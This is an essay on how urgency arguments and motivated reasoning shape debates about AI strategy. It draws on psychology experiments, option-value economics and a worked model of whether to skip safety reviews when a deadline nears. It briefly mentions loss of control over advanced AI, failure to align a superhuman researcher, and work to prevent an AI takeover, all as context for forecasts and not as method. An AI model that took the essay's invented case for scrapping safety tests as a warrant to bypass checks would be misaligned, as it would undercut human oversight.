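# Urgency and Motivated Reasoning in Arguments about AI Strategy

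## What does it mean to call an urgency argument motivated?

An urgency argument is an argument that someone must take a particular step at once because time is running out. Such arguments are common in debates about AI strategy, which concern how fast companies and governments should develop AI and under what restraints. Executives warn that a rival will win unless their company speeds up. Safety advocates warn that people will lose control of advanced AI unless everyone slows down. Both warnings rest on a window claim, the claim that an option open now will disappear or get much worse after a certain time. Some window claims are true. Others look convenient because the person making them already wanted the step, and opponents attribute these to motivated reasoning, which means searching for evidence, weighing it or stopping the search in ways that depend on what one wants to be true, usually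 without noticing.

In an invented case, an adviser tells a minister that a rival country will have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, in two years. Safety testing adds eight months to every new model at home, so the adviser concludes that the tests must be scrapped. The minister's staff then find a memo from three years ago, when nobody in the ministry was worried about the rival. In it, the same adviser wanted to scrap the same tests because they were expensive. Scrapping them is the adviser's favoured conclusion, which is a step that an urgency argument supports and that the arguer either wanted before making the window claim or gains from.

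The memo is awkward, but it is not clear what it is evidence of. It does not affect how far along the rival is, and the adviser may have found a good new reason for an old opinion.

### The argument in five premises

People who make urgency arguments tend to state a date and a demand and leave the rest to the listener. Written out, the adviser's argument needs all of this:

1. Something important will happen. (The rival will build AGI.)
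2. It will happen by a certain time. (Two years from now.)
3. An option disappears at that time. (The country can no longer catch up.)
4. The proposed step works before then. (Without the tests, the country gets there first.)
5. The usual checks cost more than they are worth. (Eight months matter more than whatever faults the tests would find.)

Arguments for stopping can take this form as well as arguments for speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. By their argument,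 the chance to make such a system safe before it starts building its successors disappears then. They write that companies are not on track to align it, meaning to give it the goals its developers intend, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training it.

Whether that step works in time is a political question. Companies would have to agree to a pause and keep to it, perhaps within months, and no forecast of research speed can show that they would. The group itself relied on a weaker form of the premise about checks when it published quickly "given the urgency of the topic" and granted that the modelling might contain errors. That seems reasonable for a blog post that invites corrections. Using the post to justify halting an industry would require a much stronger form of the premise.

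Outside AI, Jennifer Rubenstein (2015), in *Emergency Claims and Democratic Action*, proposes that political theorists study emergency claims rather than emergencies. In such a claim, particular people tell a particular audience that a situation is an emergency, and the audience accepts, ignores or rejects it. She calls these claims "Janus-faced" because both the weak and the strong can use them as weapons.

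### Timelines and fast takeoff

Much of an urgency argument can follow from two beliefs, that timelines are short and that takeoff will be fast. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of capability, and a short one gives the arguer a date. Fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within days, weeks or months. The usual mechanism is a loop in which AI that can do AI research builds a better successor, which builds the next one sooner. A fast takeoff would leave little time to react once it had begun, so anyone who wants to prevent a bad outcome has to act beforehand, probably on incomplete evidence. The arguer can therefore claim that the option of acting will vanish. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and are critical of most of them, but they observe that the story of a sudden arrival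 implies a narrow window for action "irrespective of intentionality". A person who sincerely holds both beliefs will arrive at urgency arguments by ordinary inference, so the number of such arguments is weak evidence about anyone's motives.

One can hold either of the two beliefs without the other, though. In early November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took this as strong evidence for shorter timelines and only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which automated research keeps accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR studied only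 the automation of AI research, so its report is no evidence on whether automated researchers would go on to master fields where data are harder to collect. Both can be right, because Davidson is asking whether the feedback loop inside AI research is strong enough to speed itself up, while Tadepalli is asking whether the systems it produces would be good at everything else. Some weeks before METR's report, Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, had calculated that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, while admitting that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

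### Where motive gets in

A motivated arguer can choose a convenient version of every premise, starting with which event is being forecast. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) compares two forecasts from 2026. The *State of AI Report*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. A forecasting panel called LEAP defined it as AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical tasks for at most five times what a human costs, and its median date was 2050. It is hard to tell how much of the 23-year gap comes from disagreement about AI rather than about what "AGI" means. An arguer who likes one of the dates can quote it without saying anything false. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) lists six different events that people may have in mind when they give a timeline, from the arrival of a system with particular capabilities to the death of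 everyone alive. A speaker can forecast one of these events and then draw conclusions that only follow from another.

The claim that an option will disappear deserves the same suspicion. Writers for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argue that the AI race has no finish line short of conquering a peaceful competitor. If so, coming second in a given year does some harm, but less than talk of winning and losing suggests. Sometimes the deadline is real but applies to the arguer's own aims. Loevy, in *Emergencies in Public Law*, describes two wartime leaders who hurried because they feared that peace would arrive while their policies were still easy to undo, which had little to do with fighting the war. The minister might wonder whether the arguer is similarly hurrying to get rid of the tests while fear of the rival still makes that possible.

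Motivated reasoning can most easily affect the last two premises, that the step works in time and that the checks aren't worth the time they take. Forecasters publish dates and other people score them, but hardly anyone scores estimates of how many months a country gains by dropping a test, or of the failures the test would have caught. The person best placed to estimate either is often the one asking for the exemption. Listeners also tend to direct their doubts at the date, and once they have accepted two years, the other premises seem to follow. In the invented case, the premise about checks only adds a deadline to the argument in the old memo.

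Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy outlet, quotes a warning from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that "delaying AI adoption will push all of the risk onto the next generation". The word "all" matters because, if every risk comes from delay, a check has only downsides.

In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Anna Salamon (2022) discusses people who give up sleep and hobbies on the grounds that AI risk is an emergency. She thinks suspending normal life makes sense when time is short and one has an accurate map of how to fix the problem. Without that map, she would mostly keep one's general-purpose capacities even in a short emergency, since they are likelier to help than whatever one would gain by giving them up. The same reasoning applies to testing, which is useful when nobody knows what will go wrong. One reader of her essay admitted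 being drawn to situations where "all the moves are forced moves" and the trade-offs become easy. That attraction is also a motive, and a person can have it without any financial or career interest.

### Lying, exaggeration, bias and selection

Suppose the minister decides that something is wrong with the adviser's two-year figure. People who call a claim "motivated" often conflate four quite different things, only three of which are really faults.

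The adviser may be lying: he has read the intelligence, believes the rival is ten years away, and says two.

In strategic exaggeration, the speaker sincerely believes the window for action is closing but overstates how soon. An adviser might think five years most likely and two possible, but say two because five would not move the minister. This is hard to distinguish from honest emphasis. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) titled their scenario about superhuman AI *AI 2027*. Seven months later they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year at publication, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought arrival as likely as not, were somewhat later. A reader who took the title for a median would have thought they expected superhuman AI sooner than they did. But they corrected that impression publicly, which a strategic exaggerator would have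 had good reason not to do. Seifert, in *Most policymakers cannot feel a higher sense of urgency*, recounts a conversation with someone who wanted to tell diplomats, loudly and from all sides, that humanity could be over in two to three years. That person evidently believed it, but anyone who chooses words to put pressure on listeners will be tempted to leave out the longer dates. Seifert thinks such pressure backfires anyway.

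Unconscious bias is motivated reasoning in the strict sense. The adviser believes the two-year estimate because he read the report supporting it carefully but dismissed the report with a ten-year estimate after finding a mistake on its first page. Psychologists have produced this pattern in experiments. Asking whether the adviser is sincere will not reveal the bias, because he is, so it is more useful to ask how he treated the ten-year report.

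Selection can bias advice even when nobody reasons badly. This adviser probably came to advise on the rival by thinking it mattered when colleagues did not. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, argues that people who are optimistic about AI progress are more likely to go into AI, so experts as a group will lean towards early dates even if none of them lies or engages in wishful thinking. In one collection of predictions, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that subfield, though AI Impacts conceded that expertise could also explain the gap. A companion page, *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, describes a further bias in whose predictions get heard. If ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century, those who expect it before 2050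 will mention it and the others will not. The minister's remedy is to consult people who looked into the rival and then went to work on something else.

Critics rarely say whether they mean lying, bias or selection. In a 2019 essay, Jessica Taylor called short AI timelines a "scam", which sounds like a charge of lying. But most of the evidence a critic can point to, such as a salary or an old memo, fits bias or selection just as well.

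### Three questions with separate answers

Even if the minister knows that the adviser is biased, the minister still has to determine whether the window is real and whether the conclusion follows. These two questions are logically independent of each other and of the adviser's bias, so rejecting the adviser's claim solely because of its source would be the genetic fallacy.

Heads of AI companies are the obvious example of people with a stake in near dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that these executives had erred only slightly in the direction that suited them. Reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. So a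 listener who dismissed the executives' forecasts because of their interests, and trusted the superforecasters instead, would have been further from the truth.

Biased testimony can still reveal a trend if the bias is constant. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated how much AI sped up their coding. The answers rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The forecasters grant that the employees probably overestimate, but they track the speed-up minus one, which rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If employees inflate that quantity by the same factor every time, the factor cancels out of the ratio and the twelvefold rise is accurate. The rise is overstated only if the bias is growing. Tadepalli gives some reason to doubt the level of the estimates. By October, staff polls at Anthropic had reached 12 times,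 whereas OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI, and by his calculation their answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That comparison involves two companies and two ways of asking, so it does not settle whether the trend is wrong.

An outside check is better than either. Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic stated in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, a statement that could plausibly attract investors or alarm them. By then METR had spent a few months investigating the question with deep access to the company, and it published its report the same week. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold and so had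 been too cautious in its filing.

Disclosing a stake does not answer the other questions either. The 2026 essay *the current bottleneck is political will not research* opens with its writer's admission that he runs a think tank doing the work he recommends, and with advice to readers to "discount accordingly". A reader can follow that advice and still not know whether policymakers' attention is about to lapse.

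People can sincerely believe in a deadline that isn't real. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* recounts how scientists who sincerely feared a German atomic bomb helped start the American one, and Germany decided against a comparable programme in 1942. Even if the deadline is real, the plan it is used to justify may be a bad one. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a serious possibility, and he calls a plan bad if it needs more time than that, but equally bad if it depends on the crucial events coming in 2027 and has no fallback. The adviser's plan could fail this way if the rival really is two years off but the untested model breaks down in its first month, losing the country more time than the tests would have taken. The rival could also be decades away and the tests never catch anything, in which case the minister should scrap them for reasons unrelated to the deadline,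 as the adviser said three years ago.

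## How do motives and time pressure distort judgement?

An adviser who reads one report closely and drops another at its first mistake probably thinks he has been fair to both. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda offers an explanation. She reviewed several decades of experiments and concluded that people cannot simply believe whatever they like. Someone who wants a conclusion tries to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and accepts the conclusion only if the case holds together. The bias enters while they are gathering material. They search their memories for facts and rules that help, and don't notice that they would have found different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion.

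### Building a case

In one experiment Kunda and two colleagues led some people to think introversion was desirable and others to think extraversion was, then asked them to recall their past behaviour. Those who had heard introversion praised recalled more introverted behaviour and tended to recall it first. The team also ran a version with people they had already identified as extraverts or introverts. Both groups shifted towards whichever trait the experimenters praised, but what they already knew about themselves limited the shift, and the extraverts still rated themselves far more extraverted than the introverts did.

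People also adjust related beliefs to support the one they want to hold. Klein and Kunda showed participants a man getting a perfect score on a sample of history questions. Some expected to be his partner in a trivia game and others his opponent. His future opponents rated his ability lower than his future partners did, though still above average, since they had seen the score. They also thought that luck played a bigger part in the game and that the average student was better at it, which would make a perfect score less impressive. Someone arguing for urgency can adjust his premises in the same way. If the adviser has to accept that the rival is five years away, he can still justify his demand by deciding that catching up is harder than he had thought, or that the tests rarely find anything.

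Motivated reasoning is easier when people have a lot of evidence to choose from. People usually like a stranger more once they expect to go on a date with them, but one study found no such effect among white men expecting to date a white woman when they knew little about her beyond her tastes in food and colours. Kunda suggests they had too little information to justify liking her more. AI forecasters have plenty of evidence to choose from, including benchmark scores, staff surveys and hardware trends, and honest people interpret it in different ways.

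Motives may also affect how people interpret a probability. In a 1951 experiment, children who knew how many picture cards were in a pack were more likely to predict that they would draw one when pictures won them points than when pictures lost them points. Kunda suggests that in experiments like this the wish may change what the estimate means to the person rather than the estimate itself, so that a 60 percent chance feels "somewhat likely" to someone who wants the event and "slightly likely" to someone who doesn't. Similarly, two strategists could both put the chance of AGI within two years at 20 percent, but only one of them might call it imminent.

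Another psychologist, Arie Kruglanski, proposed that bias works by stopping the search early. On his account, people with different wishes reason in much the same way but "freeze" their reasoning at different points. Kunda thought this was part of the explanation. In her view, a wish also affects which facts people consider, and it can make a search longer. A reader who finds nothing wrong with an unwelcome study's method may go on to question whether the researcher is competent. The adviser stopped on the first page of the ten-year report because the mistake there was all he needed. If he had found no mistake on that page, he might have read on to page forty.

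Psychologists argued for years over whether motives were needed to explain why people resist unwelcome conclusions. Smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on smoking, but they may already have thought smoking fairly safe. Kunda tested for a motive with an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the risk as serious. Men showed no such difference, although they had presumably heard the same things about caffeine. These results are hard to explain without a motive. Many researchers, using many kinds of experiment, have found that people are more likely to reach conclusions they want to reach, and the finding is about as solid as any in this area. Kunda was more guarded about her own explanation, that motives bias how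 people search their memories. Most of the evidence for it was indirect, and she called the case "by no means ironclad".

The high stakes people attribute to AI may not make them careful. In the experiments Kunda reviewed, people usually reasoned more thoroughly when they expected to defend their judgement or when it would affect somebody's life, but these people had no preferred answer. She suspected that for people who do have one, higher stakes would often increase the bias, because they would work harder to justify what they wanted to believe. Nobody had tested this properly when she wrote.

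### When people dislike the remedy

In much of this research, people had a stake in the fact itself, such as whether their coffee was harming them, whereas the adviser's stake is in what the minister does about the fact. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) asked whether people's feelings about a remedy affect their belief in the problem.

In one climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and then evaluated a policy for dealing with it. The policy was either a carbon tax or another form of regulation, or a free-market policy built around green technology. According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014), 22 percent of the Republicans who saw the regulatory policy believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with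 55 percent of those who saw the free-market policy. The type of policy made no difference to Democrats.

That result might apply only to Republicans, so the researchers also tested a problem whose remedy liberals would dislike. They asked people about violent home break-ins and proposed looser gun laws as the answer. Participants who favoured gun control were then more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen.

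The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because each one probably describes only a few dozen people. The experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, whom the researchers then divided by party and by policy. Some of the gap may also come from reasonable distrust of the source. A Republican who sees a carbon tax attached to a forecast may guess that political opponents produced the forecast, and trust it less for that reason. The minister's staff did something similar when they found the old memo. It would be harsh to call their doubts wishful, because they had learned something about the source.

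All of these people doubted a problem because they disliked the proposed solution. A motivated urgency argument involves the reverse, where someone exaggerates a problem because they like the proposed solution. Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025), in *Solution spillover*, call this "solution attraction". In four experiments, they took issues on which liberals and conservatives did not differ much, attached a solution that suited one side, and found that the two sides then diverged over how important the issue was. *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don’t Talk About*, which draws on an interview with Kafka and Campbell, gives the example of childhood obesity, which hardly anyone in America objected to fighting until Michelle Obama championed school lunch reforms.

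Kafka and colleagues measured how concerning people found an issue and how much priority they thought it deserved, but did not ask them to estimate when anything would happen. Their results therefore support the suspicion that a person who wants the tests gone will find the rival more alarming and, only by extension, that he will think the rival is closer. In one of the experiments, the effect was partly due to a belief that one party's gains must come at the other's expense. People who describe AI as a race between countries think in a similar way, but applying a result about parties to countries is a guess.

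These findings apply to the adviser's critics as well as to the adviser. The head of the testing office, whose staff will lose their jobs if the minister agrees, has as much reason to doubt the two-year estimate as the adviser has to believe it. An AI executive who would lose money in a pause is likely to think loss of control is improbable, and a safety advocate who dreads racing is likely to conclude that the rival is well behind. People who call a window claim convenient nearly always dislike the step it supports, and that dislike alone could make them doubt the claim. Dan Kahan, interviewed for Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, calls the research humbling, unless motivated reasoning leads us to see the bias only in people who disagree with us.

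### Deciding in a hurry

The evidence on time pressure is patchier than the evidence on motive. Time pressure matters partly because an urgency argument also hurries its audience. For example, an adviser who has had weeks to think about a rival may want a minister's decision by Friday.

In two papers from the 1980s, Kruglanski and his colleagues found that people who had to judge quickly were more prone to common errors, such as giving too much weight to whatever they heard first or staying too close to a number that came up early. They argued that time pressure creates a need to reach a conclusion, whatever it may be. Kruglanski and Donna Webster later developed this into a theory of the "need for closure", the desire for a definite answer rather than continued uncertainty. In their terms, people with a strong need for closure seize on early information and then freeze on the answer it suggests.

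A person in this state need not favour any particular conclusion. An analyst with no opinion about testing may settle on two years because it was the first figure she was given and the memo was due at five o'clock. The person who gave it to her, however, may have had an opinion, and her haste makes her more likely to adopt his figure. The experimental results plausibly extend to policy advice, but Kruglanski was an author of both early papers, so they are weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

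A deadline can also change which task people choose to do. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) examines choices between a task with a short deadline and a more valuable task that can wait. Starting with the urgent task can be sensible, since it may be easier, its reward may be more certain, or one may intend to do both. The researchers set up choices in which such reasons did not apply, and people were still drawn to the lower-paying task when it had the shorter deadline. According to the Press Herald, the effect was stronger in people who felt busy and overwhelmed. The newspaper quotes Zhu as saying that people get so caught up in the time frame that they lose sight of outcomes.

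This finding comes from small paid tasks in one set of experiments, and it has no bearing on whether a given window for action is real. But it suggests how people could go wrong even when the window is real. For example, a ministry could spend the year answering consultations as each deadline approaches and never write a plan for what to do if a model fails.

Distant deadlines can also distort judgement. Medical Xpress (2018) describes a companion paper in which people with a far-off deadline judged a task to be harder and became more likely to put it off or give up. Telling the minister that AGI is fifteen years away might therefore persuade the ministry that the problem is too hard to start on, rather than lead to calm, careful preparation.

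### Does hurry make people lie?

Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012), in *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, made the stronger claim that people under time pressure are more likely to cheat. Their participants rolled a die under a cup, where nobody else could see it, and were paid more for reporting higher numbers. The experimenters couldn't catch any individual lying, but honest reports would have followed chance. People who had to report quickly claimed more high numbers than people who could take their time. Shalvi and colleagues concluded that the self-serving answer comes automatically and that people need time to resist it.

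Within a year, Foerster, Pfister and colleagues (2013) replied in *Honesty saves time (and justifications)* that the immediate response can be the honest one. Shalvi's team answered in *Honesty requires time* that the critics' use of an eight-sided die and repeated decisions made the two studies hard to compare. They granted that people may be honest by default in some settings, but said that work from three laboratories now supported their view of tempting settings.

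That support has not held up well. The original experiments had only 72 participants each. In *Does Honesty Require Time?*, other researchers repeated the second experiment with 428 people. They preregistered their hypothesis and method, committing to both before collecting any data. Time pressure did not increase cheating, and the data were about 16 times more probable if time pressure had no effect than if it had one. Because the researchers had tested people in large groups, unlike Shalvi's team, they ran the experiment again with 297 people in small groups and again found no effect.

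Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, ran a larger preregistered study in China with 764 people. An online die let them compare each report with the actual roll, and nobody's first roll was allowed to be a six, so everyone had room to cheat. Of the participants who had 13 seconds to finish, 27 percent cheated, compared with 25 percent of those with no limit, a difference well within what chance would produce. However, the pressure was fairly mild. People with unlimited time took only about 14 seconds on average, compared with 10 for the hurried group, and the hurried group reported feeling only slightly more rushed. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

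The claim that hurry makes people dishonest is the weakest of the findings about time pressure, too weak to justify accusing anyone. If an adviser wrote a memo in an afternoon, the minister reading it has some reason to suspect that the adviser relied on the first figure he found, but very little reason to suspect that he made it up.

### The pull of emergencies

Some people may like being in a hurry. In a review comment under Anna Salamon's *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, one reader describes being drawn to forced moves, such as putting out a fire. In a fire there is no uncertainty or awkwardness, and the reader feels dragged along by reality without having to take responsibility for anything else. This is one person's introspection, but it sounds much like a need for closure. An emergency closes most open questions, which is a relief to someone who finds them tiring.

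The same reader also calls emergencies "memetically fit", meaning that claims of emergency spread easily. Anyone who convinces others that an issue is an emergency can immediately get a lot of attention and effort from them. After noticing this, the reader substantially lowered their estimate of how many real emergencies there are, even when everyone around them says there is one.

That seems right, and it resembles the bias that AI Impacts described in published predictions, where the early dates are the ones people hear. But true alarms also spread easily, and for good reason. How much to discount an alarm depends on how much more easily false alarms spread than they would if people shared only what they had checked, and the comment doesn't include an estimate of that.

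### How far the experiments reach

None of these experiments tested people who work on AI strategy. The participants were ordinary partisans, students and other volunteers, and they judged such things as coffee, burglary and the roll of a die, sometimes within seconds. An AI strategist may spend years on a single question, working in public among colleagues who disagree.

Expertise does not seem to make people immune to motivated reasoning. Kahan says that researchers have found expert scientists, at least some of the time, judging evidence by whether they liked its conclusion, and that motives can steer slow, systematic thinking as well as gut reactions. On Kunda's account, expertise could weaken or strengthen the effect of motives. A strategist knows more facts that count against a bad argument, and colleagues who score forecasts give the strategist a reason to avoid some errors. But the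 strategist also has far more material for building a respectable case for either answer. Finding out which matters more among people who forecast AI would require studying those people. Experiments on coffee drinkers and dice players cannot show how many years to adjust the adviser's estimate by.

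## When does a closing window justify acting before the usual checks?

Even if the adviser is right about the rival and has no personal stake in scrapping the tests, the minister can't tell from the two-year figure alone whether the matter is urgent. A task is urgent when it has little slack, which is the time available minus the time the task needs. A tax return due next week isn't urgent if it takes ten minutes, but a country that will need more surgeons in twelve years has to start training them now, because the training takes about that long.

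The adviser told the minister that the rival will take 24 months and the tests eight, but didn't say how long the country needs to build its own model. If the engineers need 12 months, the country can run all the tests and still finish four months ahead of the rival, so the adviser's own deadline gives no reason to drop them. If they need 20 months, full testing would make the country four months late, but halving the tests would let it finish at about the same time as the rival. If they need 30 months, the rival will finish first even if the country skips the tests.

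A distant deadline can be urgent for the same reason. Someone may expect AGI in fifteen years and also think that governments would need all fifteen to negotiate a treaty and learn to inspect each other's data centres. That person has no slack, so demanding action this year is consistent with their long timeline.

Nobody knows exactly when a window will shut, so in practice the minister has to judge slack by the chance that the rival gets there before the testers finish.

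### What waiting is worth

Economists have worked out when it is better to delay an irreversible decision. Business schools usually teach that a firm should invest whenever the expected returns, in today's money, at least equal the cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, uses an imaginary widget factory to show why this rule can be wrong. The factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 this year, and next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building today yields an expected profit of $300. A firm that waits a year and builds only if the price has risen can expect $386, because it avoids building a factory that would be worth less than it cost. The extra $86 is the option value of waiting, the firm's gain from being free to decide later.

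Waiting has this value only if the firm can't get its money back and can still invest next year. If the choice is now or never, the firm should build today and take the $300. Pindyck's example of a firm that can't wait is one that expects a competitor to enter a market with room for only one firm, and some AI executives describe their own position in a similar way. If the competitor has only some chance of taking the market during the year, the expected profit from waiting falls in proportion to that chance, and the firm does better to build now once the chance exceeds about 22 percent.

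Avinash Dixit and Pindyck developed the theory at length in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They stress that waiting brings better but never complete information, so the theory doesn't support waiting until one is sure.

Irreversibility can be a reason to act early as well as a reason to wait. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, points out that environmental policy involves both kinds. A power company can't recover what it spends on equipment to clean its emissions, which is a reason to learn more before making it buy any. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to act before learning more. AI strategists face the same problem. A company can't recall a model once strangers have copied it, but a country may not be able to regain a lead once it has lost one, and a government may find a halt hard to lift. Accelerationists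 and safety advocates can therefore both appeal to irreversibility, and each has to show that the mistake they fear is harder to undo.

### A worked example

A simple model of the minister's choice uses four numbers. The step has value V if it is sound and does harm L if it is flawed, both compared with never taking it. It is flawed with probability q. A review would find the flaw, but there is a probability p that the window closes before the review ends.

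Acting at once is worth (1−q)V − qL on average. Reviewing first is worth (1−p)(1−q)V, because the step then goes ahead only if the window is still open and the reviewers find nothing wrong. Subtracting one from the other shows that acting at once is better only if

p(1−q)V > qL.

The left side is the expected loss from the review's delay, and the right side is the damage the review is expected to prevent.

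Let V be 100, L be 500 and q be 5 percent. Skipping the review then makes sense only if p exceeds about 26 percent. If the review takes one month and the window is equally likely to shut in any of the next twelve, p is about 8 percent. Reviewing first is worth about 87 and acting at once is worth 70, so the minister should wait for the review even though the window is closing.

Different numbers can reverse the answer:

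| What changes | Acting first is better if p exceeds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% | Review |
| The review takes four months (p = 33%) | 26% | Act |
| A flaw costs 100 instead of 500 | 5% | Act |
| The chance of a flaw is 1% | 5% | Act |
| The review catches only half of flaws | 15% | Review |
| The review catches only one flaw in five | 7% | Act |
| A flaw costs 2,000 | No value is high enough | Review |

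In the last row, acting without a review is worse on average than letting the window shut. With a 5 percent chance of a flaw, this is true whenever L is above 1,900. Anyone who thinks a flawed AI system could kill everybody will probably put L far higher than that, and then even a very near deadline would not give them a good reason to skip a review that might catch the flaw. They can agree with an executive about when the window will shut and still reasonably disagree about what to do.

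The adviser's case is a closer call than it looked. Suppose the country's model is ready for testing, and "two years" means that the rival is equally likely to get there in any of the next 24 months. Eight months of tests then give a p of one third. With V at 100 and L at 500, scrapping the tests is the better choice only if the chance of a serious flaw is below about 6 percent. The tests are the minister's best way to estimate that chance. Without them, the ministry could look at how often earlier models had serious flaws when they reached the testers.

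The example makes several assumptions that favour one side or the other. It treats the loss as permanent, so L should be much smaller for a step that the minister could reverse next week. It assumes that nobody can repair a flaw the reviewers find, but often somebody can, which makes the review more valuable. It also assumes that reviewers never reject a sound step. If they sometimes do, the review is less valuable. Finally, it assumes that the window shuts all at once. A country that comes second may lose only part of V, which would shrink the left side of the inequality and make acting before the review harder to justify.

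### Why someone might sound more urgent than their forecast

A person can have a good reason to talk and act as if AI will arrive sooner than they expect. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that people trying to make AI safe should give early-arrival scenarios more effort than their probability alone would justify. If AI arrives soon, only the people already working on the problem can help, whereas many others will have joined them if it arrives in fifty years. Extra work usually achieves less when more has already been done, so a year of work now probably makes more difference if AI comes early.

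He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. Since nobody knew how hard the safety problem was, he assumed that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work done. An extra unit of work is then worth about 1/x when the total is x. He multiplied three ratios, using median guesses from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

- Early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival.
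- Work done now would be 1.5 times as well aimed at the early problem, because people can see the near future more clearly.
- The late problem would eventually receive 10 times as much work.

The product is about 3.3, so by this estimate extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, although the scenario was only about a fifth as likely.

Cotton-Barratt then built a second model in which work done today attracts more people to the field, so its effects grow over time. In that model, work aimed at late arrival came out about one and a half times as valuable. He designed the models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them. The inputs were also very uncertain. Guesses for the third ratio ran from 1.4 to 30, and across that range the first model's answer runs from about 0.5 to about 10 with the other two ratios held at their medians.

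Someone whose median date for AGI is 2045 may therefore reasonably spend most of the week preparing for 2030. A listener who hears only about that work will guess too early a median, and may mistake a sensible choice of project for exaggeration. But the argument is about where to put effort and doesn't make 2030 any more likely, so a person who relies on it should still give 2045 when asked for a forecast. The argument also mostly supports starting work early, and people who start early are less likely to have to choose between doing a check and meeting a deadline.

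Cotton-Barratt suspected that people neglect scenarios in which AI comes soon partly because they hate looking silly. If the chance that AI comes soon is 1 percent, anyone who spends twenty years preparing for it has a 99 percent chance of seeming to have wasted that time. He also saw a danger that if too many people work on these scenarios and seem confident about them, the public may stop listening when the predicted date passes without AI arriving.

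In 2015 he could say that almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to arrive late. His early period runs to 2035, and forecasters such as the AI Futures Project now expect AI to automate AI research well before then. Early scenarios are therefore more probable than his colleagues guessed, but they are also less neglected, so it isn't clear whether the argument for giving them extra weight has become stronger or weaker. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from the research group Forethought, also objects that preparatory work may achieve more if AI takes longer to arrive, because people can first gather more resources and understand the problem better. Forethought still thinks that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably do the most good if AI is between two and ten years away.

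### How long the emergency lasts and how good the map is

Anna Salamon's two conditions for suspending normal life, a short emergency and an accurate map of what is needed, apply to institutions as well as individuals. In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, she points out that someone with five hours to deal with a problem may do well to skip sleep, while someone with a year will get more done by sleeping normally. People who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage know exactly what they need, so it can make sense for them to take a mind-numbing job with long hours.

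Salamon wouldn't be very surprised if the most dangerous period for AI came within a couple of years or more than thirty years from now. Her advice to build up general abilities depends less on the date than on her view that nobody understands well how to make AI safe. If nobody knows which steps help, then q in the worked example is high for every step, including those that safety advocates recommend.

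Her point about duration also helps distinguish a single exception from a permanent change. Shortening one test to meet a deadline next week is like missing a night's sleep, while closing the testing office is more like giving up sleep for the year, because the ministry won't have its testers for the next emergency either. If the adviser wants to abolish the tests because of a two-year window, the minister should ask why they should stay abolished after the window closes.

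Holden Karnofsky's *Call to Vigilance* (2021) draws a similar distinction between getting ready and acting. It ends a series of essays about why this could be the most important century in history. Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the chance of AI that would transform the world at more than 10 percent by 2036 and about 50 percent by 2060. But he thought too many questions remained open about which actions would help and which would do harm. He asked readers to take whatever steps seemed robustly good, and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to act later, for example by learning about AI or moving into a relevant career.

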